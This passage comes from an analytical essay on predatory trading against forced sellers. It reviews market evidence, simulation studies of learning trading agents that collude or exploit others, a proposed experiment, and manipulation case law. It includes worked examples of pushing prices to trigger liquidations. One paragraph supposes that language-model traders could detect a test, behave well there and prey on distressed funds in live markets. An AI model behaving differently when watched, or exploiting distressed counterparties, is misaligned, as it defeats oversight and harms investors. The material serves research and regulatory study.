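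Using daily data, however, Arif, Ben-Rephael and Lee (2014) found in *Do Short-Sellers Profit From Mutual Funds?* that short sellers trade strongly in the opposite direction to mutual funds on the same day, and still profit from them. A predator who sold months earlier and bought back during the forced sale would produce this pattern, but so would a trader who sold to mutual funds when they were buying and never looked for funds in distress.

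### Fast trading programs and large orders

The best evidence on trading programs comes from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and usually end the day with almost no position. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) studies how ten of these firms responded to 5,136 large orders in Swedish shares between January 2011 and March 2013. Four institutional investors supplied records of the orders. The average order was worth $2.2 million and took just over four hours. The exchange published the names of the firms behind each trade, so the researchers did not have to guess which were high-frequency traders.

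At first the fast traders took the other side of an institution's order, buying when it sold. When an order lasted more than about seven hours, they switched to trading in the same direction as the institution and built a position larger than the one they had started with. A predator would have sold alongside a selling institution from the start and bought back near the end.

Van Kervel and Menkveld think a different theory, known as back-running, fits better. In this theory, the programs need time to detect that a large order is under way, and they follow it because it probably reflects good information about the company. The price impact of the orders they followed was mostly permanent, so copying those orders made more sense than betting on a rebound.

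Back-running may still cost the institution money. When the fast traders' same-direction trading was one standard deviation higher, the order cost an extra $4,480 and the fast traders earned an extra $850. The institutions seemed to notice, since their share of trading volume fell by about half after the fast traders switched sides. A fund facing a margin call could not slow its trading in this way.

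These are correlations, and van Kervel and Menkveld do not claim that the fast traders caused the higher costs. The study shows that programs can detect a persistent order and change sides, which is one of the skills a predatory trader needs. But the institutions were not forced sellers, so the study does not show how the same programs would respond to a fund in distress.

### Crypto markets, where anyone can calculate the trigger

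In most markets, a fund's margin terms are private. On some crypto lending services, anyone can look them up, because the loans are entries on a public ledger and a program enforces the terms.

Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ether, a cryptocurrency, at a price of $2,000 each and borrows $15,000 in a stablecoin, a token meant to be worth one dollar. The lending program allows liquidation once the debt reaches 80% of the deposit's value, which happens when ether falls to $1,875. Anyone may then repay part of the loan and receive some of the deposit at a discount. A liquidator who repays $7,500 might get ether worth $7,875. Bots watch for such loans and compete to repay them, often by paying higher fees to have their transactions processed first.

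A liquidator in this sense isn't necessarily a predator, because it can earn the discount without doing anything to lower the price. The lender needs someone to repay the debt before the deposit is worth less than the loan. In *Liquidations* (2020), Perez, Werner and colleagues found that bots on the lending service Compound had become fast enough to liquidate more than 70% of eligible loans immediately. In *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021), Qin, Zhou and colleagues examined four large lending services over about two years. Liquidators received about $807 million of collateral and made about $64 million in profit. They concluded that the rules paid liquidators well but sold more of the borrowers' collateral than necessary.

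A trader can also profit by pushing the price down to cause liquidations. Imagine that ether trades at $1,900, that each ether sold lowers the price by one cent and each ether bought raises it by one cent, and that many loans become eligible for liquidation at $1,875. A trader sells 2,500 ether, which brings the price to $1,875. Liquidators repay the loans and immediately sell the 4,000 ether they receive, which lowers the price to $1,835. The trader then buys back 2,500 ether for an average of $40 less than they sold it for, and makes $100,000 before costs. If the liquidators had kept the ether, the trader would only have broken even before costs.

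Such an attack is hard to tell from an accident. On 26 November 2020, the stablecoin DAI briefly rose to about $1.30 on Coinbase, the exchange whose price Compound used. DAI borrowers suddenly appeared to owe 30% more, and liquidators seized about $89 million of collateral. Somebody may have bought DAI to cause this, but a brief shortage of sellers would have left the same record.

Many crypto traders use futures instead of loans, often with leverage of 20 times or more. The exchange closes a losing position when the margin runs out. On Hyperliquid, an exchange that records trades on a public ledger, anyone can see large positions and estimate their liquidation prices. In March 2025, traders there openly recruited others to push up the price of bitcoin and liquidate someone who had bet more than $400 million on a fall. The intention to cause a forced trade is rarely so explicit. The attempt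 failed, and the target, who had added margin, closed the position at a profit.

The largest wave of liquidations so far followed President Trump's announcement on 10 October 2025 of an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Crypto prices fell steeply, and the data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions liquidated within a day, affecting about 1.6 million traders. Each liquidation of a bet on rising prices is a forced sale, so it could push prices lower and trigger more liquidations even without a predator.

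*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) uses Hyperliquid's records to study what happened when ordinary liquidations could no longer cover traders' losses. The exchange closed winning traders' positions, a total of $2.1 billion in 12 minutes. This cut short the profits of everyone who had bet on a fall, including any predators. The study is about how an exchange should share out losses and does not examine whether anyone had sold to trigger the liquidations.

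Suspicion centred on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. The token USDe, which is meant to be worth a dollar, dropped to about $0.65 there while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Many traders had used it as collateral, so the drop brought their accounts nearer to liquidation. Some people alleged a deliberate attack, but market makers withdrawing their offers to buy in a panic could have had the same effect.

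### Which conditions for predation the evidence supports

The strongest evidence concerns what other traders know about the forced trade. Floor traders bought ahead of PI7's customers during the crisis but not earlier in the year, and institutions were more likely to sell alongside a distressed fund if they shared its broker. The effects of public knowledge are more mixed. Short interest rose before mutual funds' forced sales, but Bessembinder and colleagues found little or no predation on the oil fund, which announced its trading dates and was not in distress.

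Trades also moved prices more when traders were under pressure, as the model requires. Cai estimates that net purchases of 1,000 contracts by PI7's customers raised the price of a contract by about $6 in normal times and about $18 during the crisis. Choosing PI7 for its fit with the price may have inflated this estimate, but *Price discovery in a market under stress* (2005) also found that trades in Treasury notes moved prices more on stressful days that autumn.

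The evidence is mixed on whether predators prefer less liquid assets. Chen and colleagues found that short interest rose by about a third before forced sales of small companies' shares, but hardly at all for large companies. Barbon and colleagues found more predation in larger and more liquid stocks. Distressed funds tend to sell those stocks first, and other institutions are more likely to own them already and so can sell without borrowing shares. A predator may also accept a smaller price movement if the stock is easier to buy and sell.

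There is much less evidence on the number of predators and their spare capacity, which determine whether rivals buy or sell in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model. Researchers can see that an institution sold during a forced sale, but they can seldom see how much it could have bought. Evidence of traders causing a forced sale is also scarce. Nearly all the measured cases involve a seller who was already in trouble.

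None of these studies identifies a learning agent. Cai's data cover people trading in a pit in 1998. Barbon and colleagues' data end in 2014 and van Kervel and Menkveld's in 2013, and the records show which firm traded but not how its programs chose their trades. Even on Hyperliquid, the public can see the trades but not the code behind an account. Bots that liquidate loans don't need to learn, because they can follow a fixed rule based on a price and a threshold.

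The data weaken the sceptics' argument that forced sales are too rare to learn from. Barbon and colleagues studied 385 sales of about 22 stocks each, which gives roughly 8,500 cases in which a fund had to sell a particular stock quickly. Crypto markets produce many more forced sales. A single firm would see only some of these, but 30% of the predators in the study preyed on more than ten sales.

A fund that sells at the start of a rival's liquidation and buys back a week later has the same trading record whether a manager acted on a tip, a programmer wrote a rule or an agent learned the strategy from its profits. Telling these apart requires the program's training history or a controlled experiment.

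## What learning agents have done in simulated markets

In a simulated market, researchers can record every step of an agent's training, then rerun the market without the agent to see what its trades changed. Economists and computer scientists have used this method to study agents that collude, manipulate prices or trade around large orders. None of the experiments below includes a fund forced to sell by a margin call, but several reproduce part of that situation.

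### Agents that learn not to compete

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market where several speculators are the only traders who know what an asset is worth. In each period the asset gets a new value and everyone trades once. The speculators trade against noise traders, whose orders are random, and against a large group of investors who look only at the price. A market maker sets the price. Each speculator is a Q-learning agent that has a memory of one period and cannot communicate with the others.

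Speculators who compete reduce each other's profits by moving the price against each other. Suppose two of them know that a share is worth $10 more than its current price, and each share either one buys raises the price both pay by $1. If each buys the amount that maximizes its own profit given the other's order (a Nash equilibrium), they buy 3.33 shares each and make $11.11 each. If both bought only 2.5 shares, each would make $12.50, but either could then make $14.06 by buying 3.75 shares while the other still bought 2.5.

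The speculators can deter cheating with a price-trigger strategy, in which they hold back while the price stays near the level their restraint should produce and trade aggressively once it strays too far. In the example, the price should rise by $5, and a cheat pushes it up by $6.25. The extra $1.25 is obvious if noise traders typically move the price by 10 cents, but nobody can tell it from chance if they typically move it by $5. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders cannot sustain this kind of restraint when noise is high, or when other investors already keep the price close to the asset's expected value.

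The learning agents made more than the competitive profit when noise was low or high, but not in between. At low noise they had learned price-trigger strategies, and their extra profit came mainly from investors who look only at the price. At high noise they had learned to trade too cautiously, and their extra profit came mainly from noise traders. Goldstein calls the low-noise behavior "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise behavior "artificial stupidity".

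The excessive caution comes from the way Q-learning handles bad luck. Suppose cautious trading always earns 5, while aggressive trading either earns 28 or loses 12, with equal odds, for an average of 8. An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 that considers only immediate profit starts with the correct estimate of 8 for aggressive trading. One loss lowers the estimate to 6 and a second lowers it to 4.2. The agent now prefers caution, and if it has stopped exploring, it never trades aggressively again and so never corrects its estimate. After a run of good luck, the agent keeps trading aggressively, so its estimate comes back down.

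Unlike a predator, which has to sell more, these agents profit by trading less. The experiment is still relevant to whether several predators could cooperate by delaying their purchases. Brunnermeier and Pedersen rule out such cooperation because traders cannot see each other's trades, but Dou and colleagues' agents inferred enough from the price alone to cooperate. They did so only in quiet markets, however, and forced sales tend to happen in noisy ones. The profit from selling into a falling market varies widely, so a Q-learner in a noisy market might well abandon predation for the same reason it abandons aggressive trading.

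### Agents that build a bubble and unwind it together

The agents in the collusion experiment only react to past outcomes. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) presents Dou's later work with Goldstein and Ji on agents that also anticipate how their present trades will change the market later. The three call this AI planning.

Their market includes a few informed speculators, *positive-feedback investors*, who buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen, and *constrained arbitrageurs*, who trade against prices that look wrong but don't have enough capital to correct them. The speculators can therefore push the price away from the asset's value, wait for the feedback investors to push it further, and then trade in the opposite direction. Buying first creates a bubble, while selling first creates what Dou calls a negative bubble, in which the price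 is too low.

In a simplified negative bubble, a share trades at its true value of $100, and each share sold lowers the price by $1 while each share bought raises it by $1. Two speculators sell 5 shares each, at an average of $95, which brings the price to $90. Feedback investors then sell once, half a share for every dollar of the fall, and their 5 shares bring the price to $85. The speculators buy back their 10 shares at an average of $90 and make $50 between them. Without the feedback investors, they would have bought back at an average of $95 and made nothing.

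Cooperation is profitable because a larger initial price fall draws in more followers. A speculator who sold 5 shares alone would make $12.50, while each of the two makes $25 when they sell together. But Dou describes two obstacles to such coordination.

**Time inconsistency.** A plan that suits everyone at the start may no longer do so once the bubble is large. When the price reaches $85, each speculator wants to buy first, because the first buyer makes $37.50 and leaves $12.50 for the other. If both foresee this, each has a reason to buy earlier, before the feedback investors have finished selling, and the bubble may never form.

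In the collusion experiment, the agents punish one that cheats by competing hard. Here, if one speculator holds back at the start, no large bubble appears, so the others have little way to punish it.

Dou reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning with a planning module overcame both obstacles without communicating, using what the paper calls compounded price-trigger rules. When feedback trading was strong, the agents settled on strategies that created bubbles, exploited the feedback investors and made the market considerably more fragile. In the example Goldstein describes, good news raises the asset's value, and the agents buy until the price is well above that value, then sell until the price returns to it. Ordinary Q-learning agents in the same market did not do this.

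This experiment comes closest to Hall's fear that an agent could learn to cause forced sales, because a leveraged fund behaves much like a positive-feedback investor. In the earlier margin-call example, the fund's forced sale lowered the price by another 42 cents for each dollar of the original fall, compared with 50 cents in the example above. But a margin call has a threshold. A small price fall doesn't force a fund with spare equity to sell, so an agent experimenting with small trades would see no response. Feedback investors respond to every price movement, which makes the strategy easier to discover.

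Planning agents do not always destabilize the market. In another abstract by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in the conference programme for the Association of Financial Economists' *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026), AI arbitrageurs could coordinate either to correct wrong prices or to ride bubbles, and which dominated depended on the market. During a forced sale, an agent correcting a price that was too low would buy.

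A single agent can also learn to manipulate prices if the market allows it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) gives a limited sample of data to both a reinforcement learner and a traditional method that first estimates a model of the market, and compares the two. The learner found profitable round trips, in which a trader buys and later sells the same amount. These round trips exploit flaws in how the market prices trades and don't require another trader to be in distress. They would earn nothing in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, so the experiment is more about manipulation than predation.

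### A market maker that knows a large order is coming

Predators also need to profit from an order that someone else has to complete. In *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a market maker while a fixed script executed a large order at a steady rate of about one share a second. Their simulator reproduces an exchange's list of waiting orders, and each trade makes further trades more likely, as in real markets. The researchers told the market maker whether the large order was present and whether it was buying or selling.

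They then ran 20 test sessions with a buy order and 20 with a sell order. The table gives the market maker's Sharpe ratio (average profit relative to how much profit varies) and the large order's cost in hundredths of a percent.

| | Buy order | Sell order |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker's Sharpe ratio before the order | 39.63 | 38.18 |
| Market maker's Sharpe ratio during the order | 150.43 | −4.96 |
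| Cost of the order without the market maker | 7.05 | 10.36 |
| Cost of the order with the market maker | 0.24 | 2.31 |

The market maker learned to profit from the buy order but lost money on the sell order, which resembles a forced sale. It typically held 6 shares during buy orders and 4 during sell orders, compared with none without a large order. A predator would have sold its shares before the price fell. With further training, the typical holding converged to 2 shares during both buy and sell orders, so Jafree and colleagues tested the earlier version.

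The large order became cheaper to carry out in both cases, even when the market maker was making much more money from it. This gives some support to the view that informed rivals cushion large sales, but the comparison is not quite fair because the order seems to have been about half as large in the sessions with the market maker. It began halfway through those 300-second sessions, whereas it ran for the full 300 seconds in the others. Jafree and colleagues found that price impact grew roughly with the square root of the amount traded, so halving the order would reduce the expected costs to about 5.0 and 7.3. The measured costs were still well below those figures. Some of the remaining saving may have come simply from having another trader willing to buy and sell.

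The design also made predation difficult. The agent could only place and cancel orders at the best available prices and wait for somebody to trade with it, so it could not sell immediately, as a predator in a hurry would. The large order was also only about 4.5% of the rest of the market's volume. When an earlier version of the market maker, which had not trained with the large order, faced one 1.8 times as big as the rest of the market, its Sharpe ratio fell below −90. A real market maker with such losses would probably stop trading, leaving the forced seller with fewer buyers.

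### Two agents that must both sell

Agents that are all trying to sell can also prey on one another. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2026), two agents each have to sell 100 shares, priced at $10, in ten steps. Each sale has a lasting effect that lowers the price for both agents, and a temporary effect that lowers it further for the seller alone. The agents use double deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of values in ordinary Q-learning with neural networks and uses a second network to check the first one's estimates. Each agent sees the time, the price and its own remaining shares, but not the other agent's trades.

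Each agent gets a better price by selling before the other has pushed the price down, so in the Nash equilibrium both sell quickly at first. Their total cost would be lower if both spread their sales evenly. The costs below are calculated from Lillo and Macrì's formulas, ignoring the coin toss that decides who trades first within each step. Cost is the amount by which the sale proceeds fall short of the $1,000 that the shares were worth at the start.

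| | First agent's cost | Second agent's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both sell evenly | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| Both follow the Nash equilibrium | $11.22 | $11.22 |
| First agent takes full advantage of a second that sells evenly | $9.68 | $13.40 |

Cooperation saves each agent only 22 cents compared with the equilibrium, while exploiting a cooperative rival saves $1.32. The exploited agent, which sells more slowly, loses $2.40, so the faster seller gains about 55% of that loss. This share is within the range of a half to four-fifths that Carlin and colleagues derived for predators.

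Lillo and Macrì trained 20 separate pairs of agents at each of three levels of price noise. With almost no noise, most pairs paid less than the equilibrium cost and came close to selling evenly. With moderate or heavy noise, only about half the pairs did. In most of the others, one agent sold faster and paid less while the slower one paid more, a pattern Lillo and Macrì describe as predatory. The average schedule across all pairs still looks cooperative because the fast and slow sellers cancel out.

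The experiment is therefore only partial evidence against predation. Agents that could have competed hard often settled near the cooperative outcome, but in many cases there was a clear winner and loser. Lillo and Macrì also do not conclude that the agents colluded, because collusion in the usual sense requires agents to punish a rival that stops cooperating, and the experiment did not test for that.

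*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) moves towards such a test with a more recent liquidation game. Both agents again had lower costs than in the Nash equilibrium. Their costs had repeatedly come close to the Nash level during training in all ten runs, so they had not simply failed to explore it. The researchers then fixed one agent's schedule and trained the other to exploit it, as a step towards finding out whether agents retaliate.

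Lillo and Macrì's agents could not have become full predators, because they were only allowed to sell. If the first agent could also buy, its best response to a rival that sells evenly would be to sell about 107 shares, 7 more than it owns, and buy 7 back in the last two steps. Both agents also had to sell everything by the same deadline, whereas a predator normally has more time than its victim.

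### Agents that attack together

A predator may also need others to join in before a weak target will fail. *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) studies this with a game based on attacks on a fixed exchange rate. Two Q-learning agents independently choose whether to attack, which costs 18. A successful attack pays each attacker a random amount averaging 50. In nearly all rounds, the attack succeeds only if both agents take part. In those rounds, agents that attack together make 32 each at the average payoff, and an agent that attacks alone loses 18.

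Economic theory predicts that either outcome can last, because both agents attack if they expect an attack and neither attacks if they don't. Yang ran 1,000 sessions of each version of the game and found that agents with no information about the payoff could settle on attacking. People in a comparable laboratory experiment, who knew the payoff, reached the crisis outcome only 12% of the time.

The early, random phase of training helps explain the difference. An agent choosing at random attacks half the time, so attacking earns the other agent 0.5 × 50 − 18 = 7 on average, while staying out earns nothing. Both agents learn to attack as a result. If the cost were 30 instead of 18, attacking would lose 5 on average during this phase, and the agents would probably learn to stay out, even though a joint attack would still earn them 20 each.

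Yang also gave the agents noisy signals of the payoff. They learned to attack when the signal was above a threshold. When the signals were poor, the agents attacked less readily than theory predicts but more readily than people do. When the signals were accurate, the agents could attack too readily and lose money on average. Public signals made crises less likely but harder to predict. Agents sometimes also coordinated on a signal unrelated to the payoff.

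Yang's currency is like a bank that Brunnermeier and Oehmke would call vulnerable, because each fails only if enough people attack. But Yang's game has no market price, and its attackers do not have to buy anything back. They only help each other, whereas two predators that have forced a fund to sell then compete for its shares. The experiment shows that agents can find a joint attack by trial and error, but not that they could manage the buying that follows in a predatory trade.

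### Would the results hold in a real market?

In a discussion of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang questions whether firms would train agents for so long before using them, because training in a live market is expensive, conditions change from one episode to the next, and there may be too few observations. Lillo and Macrì's agents each practised 5,000 complete liquidations, 13 times the number of distressed sales that Barbon and colleagues found in US records from 1999 to 2014.

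Training in a simulator gets around the shortage, but the agent also learns from the simulator's errors. Lillo and Macrì, for example, keep price impact constant. An agent trained with the wrong mix of lasting and temporary impact could learn to sell when buying would be profitable.

**Simple learners.** A table with a one-period memory is a crude model of a trading firm's software. Research on other markets by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, cited by Lillo and Macrì, found that simple Q-learners cooperated by mistake because they explored too little, and that more sophisticated algorithms did not. But the agents in both liquidation games used neural networks and still paid less than in the Nash equilibrium.

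Trading agents built on language models differ from Q-learners even more. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language-model traders bought into price bubbles despite identifying the asset as overvalued, aiming to sell before the price fell. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B with and without step-by-step reasoning. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs where the agents reasoned and in none of the 40 where they didn't. Results from one kind of agent may therefore not apply to another, even one built on the same model.

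Language-model agents can also deepen a crash without preying on anyone. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), adding 400 agents based on the DeepSeek model to a market already crashing increased the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. The cause could simply be many copies of one model selling on the same news, which is closer to the herding Danielsson and Uthemann describe than to predation.

**Sensitivity to settings.** Dou and colleagues found that when their agents explored more, they needed a lower learning rate to sustain highly profitable price-trigger collusion. In noisy markets, the agents' excessive caution increased with the learning rate. In Yang's attack game, agents were more likely to attack if they had lower learning rates or explored for longer. Agents in the same market can therefore behave differently because of settings that a firm's engineers chose for unrelated reasons.

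Dou and colleagues also gave every agent the same algorithm and settings. They consider this important for collusion, though not essential. They expect firms to use similar systems because the firms build on the same underlying models. They also argue that no agent would gain by upgrading, since its rivals would upgrade too and the extra profits would disappear. This argument is weak, because the first firm to upgrade would profit until the others caught up.

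Agents with identical settings do not always end up behaving alike. Yang suggests that learning agents may settle into a stable mixture of strategies across repeated runs, rather than the single equilibrium that economists look for. Lillo and Macrì's results fit this description, with some pairs cooperating and others producing a winner and a loser. Reporting only averages would hide the predatory pairs.

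In Jafree and colleagues' simulation, the large order follows a script and never slows down, however much the trading costs. The institutions in van Kervel and Menkveld's data slowed down once fast traders began to follow them. A script is still fairly realistic for a forced seller, because the fund makes its real choices earlier, when it decides how much to borrow and how much cash to keep.

Goldstein gives another reason to consider the simulation results quite credible for real markets. In experiments with people, researchers worry that participants will act differently outside the laboratory. Goldstein thinks this is unlikely to be a problem with AI agents, since they do not know the difference between a laboratory and a real market.

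Lillo and Macrì's Q-learning agents saw only the time, the price and their own holdings, so they could not know they were in an experiment. But this does not make the simulated market realistic. When agents trained in an almost noiseless market were tested in a noisy one, or the other way round, they went on selling much as they had in training. An agent that cannot tell two markets apart will use the strategy it learned in one when it trades in the other, whether or not that strategy is still profitable.

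Goldstein's argument concerns reinforcement learners, and it would be a mistake to extend it to trading agents built on language models, because its premise fails for some of those models. Developers have reported that their most capable models can sometimes tell a test from real use. Such a model might behave well in a simulation but prey on a distressed fund in a live market. It might also be more ruthless in a simulation because it treats the fund as a character in a game.

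### An experiment with a forced seller

A direct test could use the two-trader example from Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, replacing the fund's rival with a learning agent that is allowed to buy and sell. In some episodes, an outside loss would force the fund to sell all its shares. In others, the fund would set out to sell the same number by choice and stop if the price fell too far, or it would not sell at all. News would move the price at random in every episode.

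The agent would count as a predator if it sold during the forced sale, bought back afterwards and left the fund with less money than if the agent had not traded. If the agent sold in the same way when the fund was selling by choice, it would have learned to anticipate large orders in general. Selling more heavily when the fund was forced to sell would show that the agent had learned to recognise distress.

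Changing the lender's limit tests whether the agent can learn to cause a forced sale. In the earlier bear-raid example, the raid works if the lender forces a sale when the fund's equity falls to 64, but not if the limit is 60. With a trading cost of 1 per share, selling 8 shares and buying them back earns 48 in the first case and loses 16 in the second. An agent that has learned to cause distress should attack only in the first case, while one that merely sells when prices are falling should behave the same way in both. One version of the test could show the agent the limit, and another could require the agent to discover it.

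Researchers should also replay every episode with the same news but with the agent inactive. If the fund fails only when the agent is trading, the agent caused the failure. This comparison, which is impossible with real market data, would distinguish predation from an ordinary crash.

The market should also vary, because whether preying or buying is more profitable depends on how much of the price impact lasts, how many rivals there are and how much they can buy. Agents that switched between the two at about the right point would have learned when distress is worth exploiting, while any that preyed in every market would be acting out of habit and losing money.

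To answer the objections to the existing experiments, researchers would need to test agents with different algorithms and settings in markets the agents had not trained in. They could make forced sales common in one training run and limit them to one day in 250 in another, to test whether rarity prevents learning. Eventually, the fund should also be a learning agent that chooses how much to borrow and whether to announce its sale. With language models, researchers could describe the same market as a simulation in some runs and as live trading in others, then compare how often the model preys on the fund.

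## Where lawful exploitation ends and manipulation begins

An experiment like that could show that an agent had learned to push a fund past its lender's limit, but not whether the agent's owner had broken the law. The main market-abuse laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom don't mention predatory trading by name. A regulator would have to show that it falls under rules written for other conduct, such as luring the public into buying a share, misusing a client's order or faking demand.

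### What the rules require

Section 9(a)(2) of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids a series of trades that moves a security's price, or creates active trading in it, if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Its classic target was a group that traded a share heavily to draw in the public. Its literal wording also describes someone who sells shares in order to make a fund sell.

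Section 10(b) of the same act forbids any "manipulative or deceptive device" that breaks the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that carelessness alone does not violate Section 10(b). Most appeal courts accept recklessness as enough, which roughly means ignoring a danger so obvious that the trader must have known about it.

Futures and swaps come under the Commodity Exchange Act, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces. Under the older test for price manipulation, the CFTC must show that a trader could influence prices, that an artificial price existed, and that the trader caused it and specifically intended to do so. An artificial price is one that does not reflect legitimate supply and demand, so a court has to decide which supply and demand is legitimate. In 2010 Congress added a ban on spoofing and a ban on manipulative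 and deceptive devices, the latter modelled on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act.

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, prohibits front-running in Rule 5270. A firm that has material, non-public information about an imminent block order (generally 10,000 shares or more) may not trade in that security until the information is public or out of date. The rule exempts trades that help fill the client's order and trades the firm can show were unrelated to it, for instance because an information barrier kept its traders from learning of the order.

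The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept nearly unchanged after leaving the EU, defines manipulation mainly by its effects. A trader whose order has a forbidden effect can defend it only by showing that they placed it for legitimate reasons and that it followed a practice the regulator has formally accepted. The regulation's examples include algorithmic orders that give a misleading signal by starting or reinforcing a trend.

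| Rule | State of mind | Effect on the price | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Purpose of inducing others to trade | Trades move the price or create active trading | Not in the text |
| Exchange Act, section 10(b) | Intent, or recklessness in most courts | Artificial effect, in manipulation cases | Required, but courts disagree about what counts |
| Commodity Exchange Act, price manipulation | Specific intent to create an artificial price | Artificial price, except for an attempt | Not required |
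| Commodity Exchange Act, manipulative devices | Intent or recklessness | None required | Required |
| Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing | Intent to cancel the order before it trades | None required | No separate proof required |
| FINRA Rule 5270 | None, but the firm must have the information | None required | Not required |
| Market Abuse Regulation, article 12(1)(a) | None in the text | Misleading signal or abnormal price, or the likelihood of one | Not required |

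Criminal cases are stricter than the last row suggests. EU law requires member states to criminalise serious manipulation only when it is intentional, and the main UK offence covers people who intended to create a false or misleading impression.

### Can a real sale in the open market be manipulative?

Unlike a spoofer, whose orders misrepresent its intentions, a predator actually sells shares at a publicly visible price. US courts have disagreed for decades about whether a bad motive can make such a trade manipulative.

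In *United States v. Mulheren* (1991), the company Gulf & Western was willing to buy out the speculator Ivan Boesky at the last traded price. Boesky wanted $45 a share, slightly above the market price, and made this fairly plain in a conversation with the trader John Mulheren. Mulheren then bought 75,000 shares on the exchange. The price reached $45, and Boesky sold minutes later. Mulheren lost about $64,000 on the shares that day. A jury convicted him, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, reversed the verdict. The judges assumed, with some misgivings, that buying shares solely to move their price could be a crime. They found too little evidence that this was Mulheren's only purpose, since an investor who liked the company might have made the same trades.

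Another appeal court, the Third Circuit, took a narrower view in *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001). GFL had lent money in exchange for notes that it could convert into shares, and the lower the market price, the more shares it received. It then sold the shares short. The borrower said GFL did this to depress the price, but the court held that real short sales were not manipulative unless something about them deceived the market. The case resembles the attack on a margin limit, because in both a trader gains when its own sales move a price that someone else's contract depends on.

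The futures cases depend more on what counts as an artificial price. In *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) the defendants were the trading firm DRW and its founder, Donald Wilson. DRW had worked out that the terms of an interest-rate futures contract made the contract worth more than its official daily price, and it bought a large position. In 2011 it repeatedly placed higher bids during the 15-minute period used to help set that price. Nobody accepted the bids, but the official price rose and DRW received payments from the other side. The CFTC argued that the resulting price was artificial because DRW had bid in order to move it.

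The judge rejected this reasoning as circular. DRW's bids were genuine offers that any trader could have accepted, and DRW thought the contract was worth even more. Wanting to move a price was not the same as wanting to make it artificial. The judge added that "it is not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties". A forced seller could argue that their case is different because DRW's bids moved the price towards the contract's value, whereas a predator's sales push it away. But the lower price in the 8-share example is what the long-term investors were willing to pay for the shares on offer, so it seems to reflect supply and demand.

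*Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021) is more encouraging for victims. Credit Suisse had issued notes that rose in value when investors expected calm markets and fell when they expected turbulence. When turbulence increased, the bank had to buy futures on expected volatility to hedge, which raised the futures' price and lowered the notes' value. In February 2018 the notes lost about 96% of their value in a day. Investors alleged that the bank had seen this happen on a smaller scale, issued millions of extra notes to make the next collapse larger, and then bought futures to destroy the notes' value and profit by redeeming them cheaply.

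The Second Circuit allowed the manipulation claim to proceed, holding that ordinary open-market trades can be manipulative when the trader has manipulative intent. Because it was ruling on a motion to dismiss, the court assumed the investors' allegations were true without deciding whether they were. The investors also said the bank misled them by warning only that its hedging might affect the notes when the bank knew it would. A predatory trader that never issued anything to its victim makes no such statement.

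A predator's legal position therefore depends on where the case is heard and what was traded. For shares, intent can be enough in New York, but in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, the victim must also prove some deception. For futures, the older test requires proof that the price was artificial, and a trader's admission of wanting to move the price is not enough.

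### Mango Markets: following the code and breaking the law

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg borrowed more than $100 million from Mango Markets, an automated crypto platform that lent against the value of its users' positions. He did this by moving a price that the platform's program relied on. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), he opened two accounts and took opposite positions in a future on the platform's own token, MNGO. He then bought large amounts of the token on three other platforms, which raised its price and increased the value of the account that had bet on a rise.

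Suppose, with invented figures, that one account had bet that 100 tokens priced at $1 would rise, and the other had bet that they would fall. If the price went to $5, the first account would show a $400 gain and the second a $400 loss. Eisenberg could borrow against the gain, withdraw the money and abandon both accounts. Once the purchases stopped and the price fell back, the collateral would be nearly worthless. In fact, Eisenberg also sold tokens to push the price down and borrowed against the other account.

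Four days later Eisenberg publicly described this as a "highly profitable trading strategy" made up of legal open-market actions. A New York jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out all three verdicts. On the two commodities charges, the judge accepted that Eisenberg had manipulated the token's price but found too little connection with New York for a trial there. On wire fraud, the judge entered an acquittal because Eisenberg had told the platform nothing false. The platform's program measured the collateral's market price, and the platform neither prohibited manipulation nor required repayment.

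Even after the acquittal, a trade that a platform's code allows can still be manipulation. WilmerHale points out that the code mattered only to what Eisenberg had represented to Mango Markets. The judge assessed his purchases on the other platforms by their effect on the wider market. A trader who sells ether on one exchange to set off liquidations at a crypto lender would face the same test, even if the lender's code plainly permits the liquidations.

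The case is unfinished. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department had to decide whether to pursue the two commodities charges again. Prosecutors have appealed against the wire-fraud acquittal, and there appears to be no ruling so far. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, prosecutors argued in a brief of 22 December 2025 that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that the platform's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also argued that Mango's program was no different in principle from the software a bank uses to approve loans.

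That last argument matters beyond crypto. If a lie to an automated lender can count as fraud only when the lender's program requests information, firms that replace staff with software lose some of the protection of fraud law.

### One forced sale and five traders

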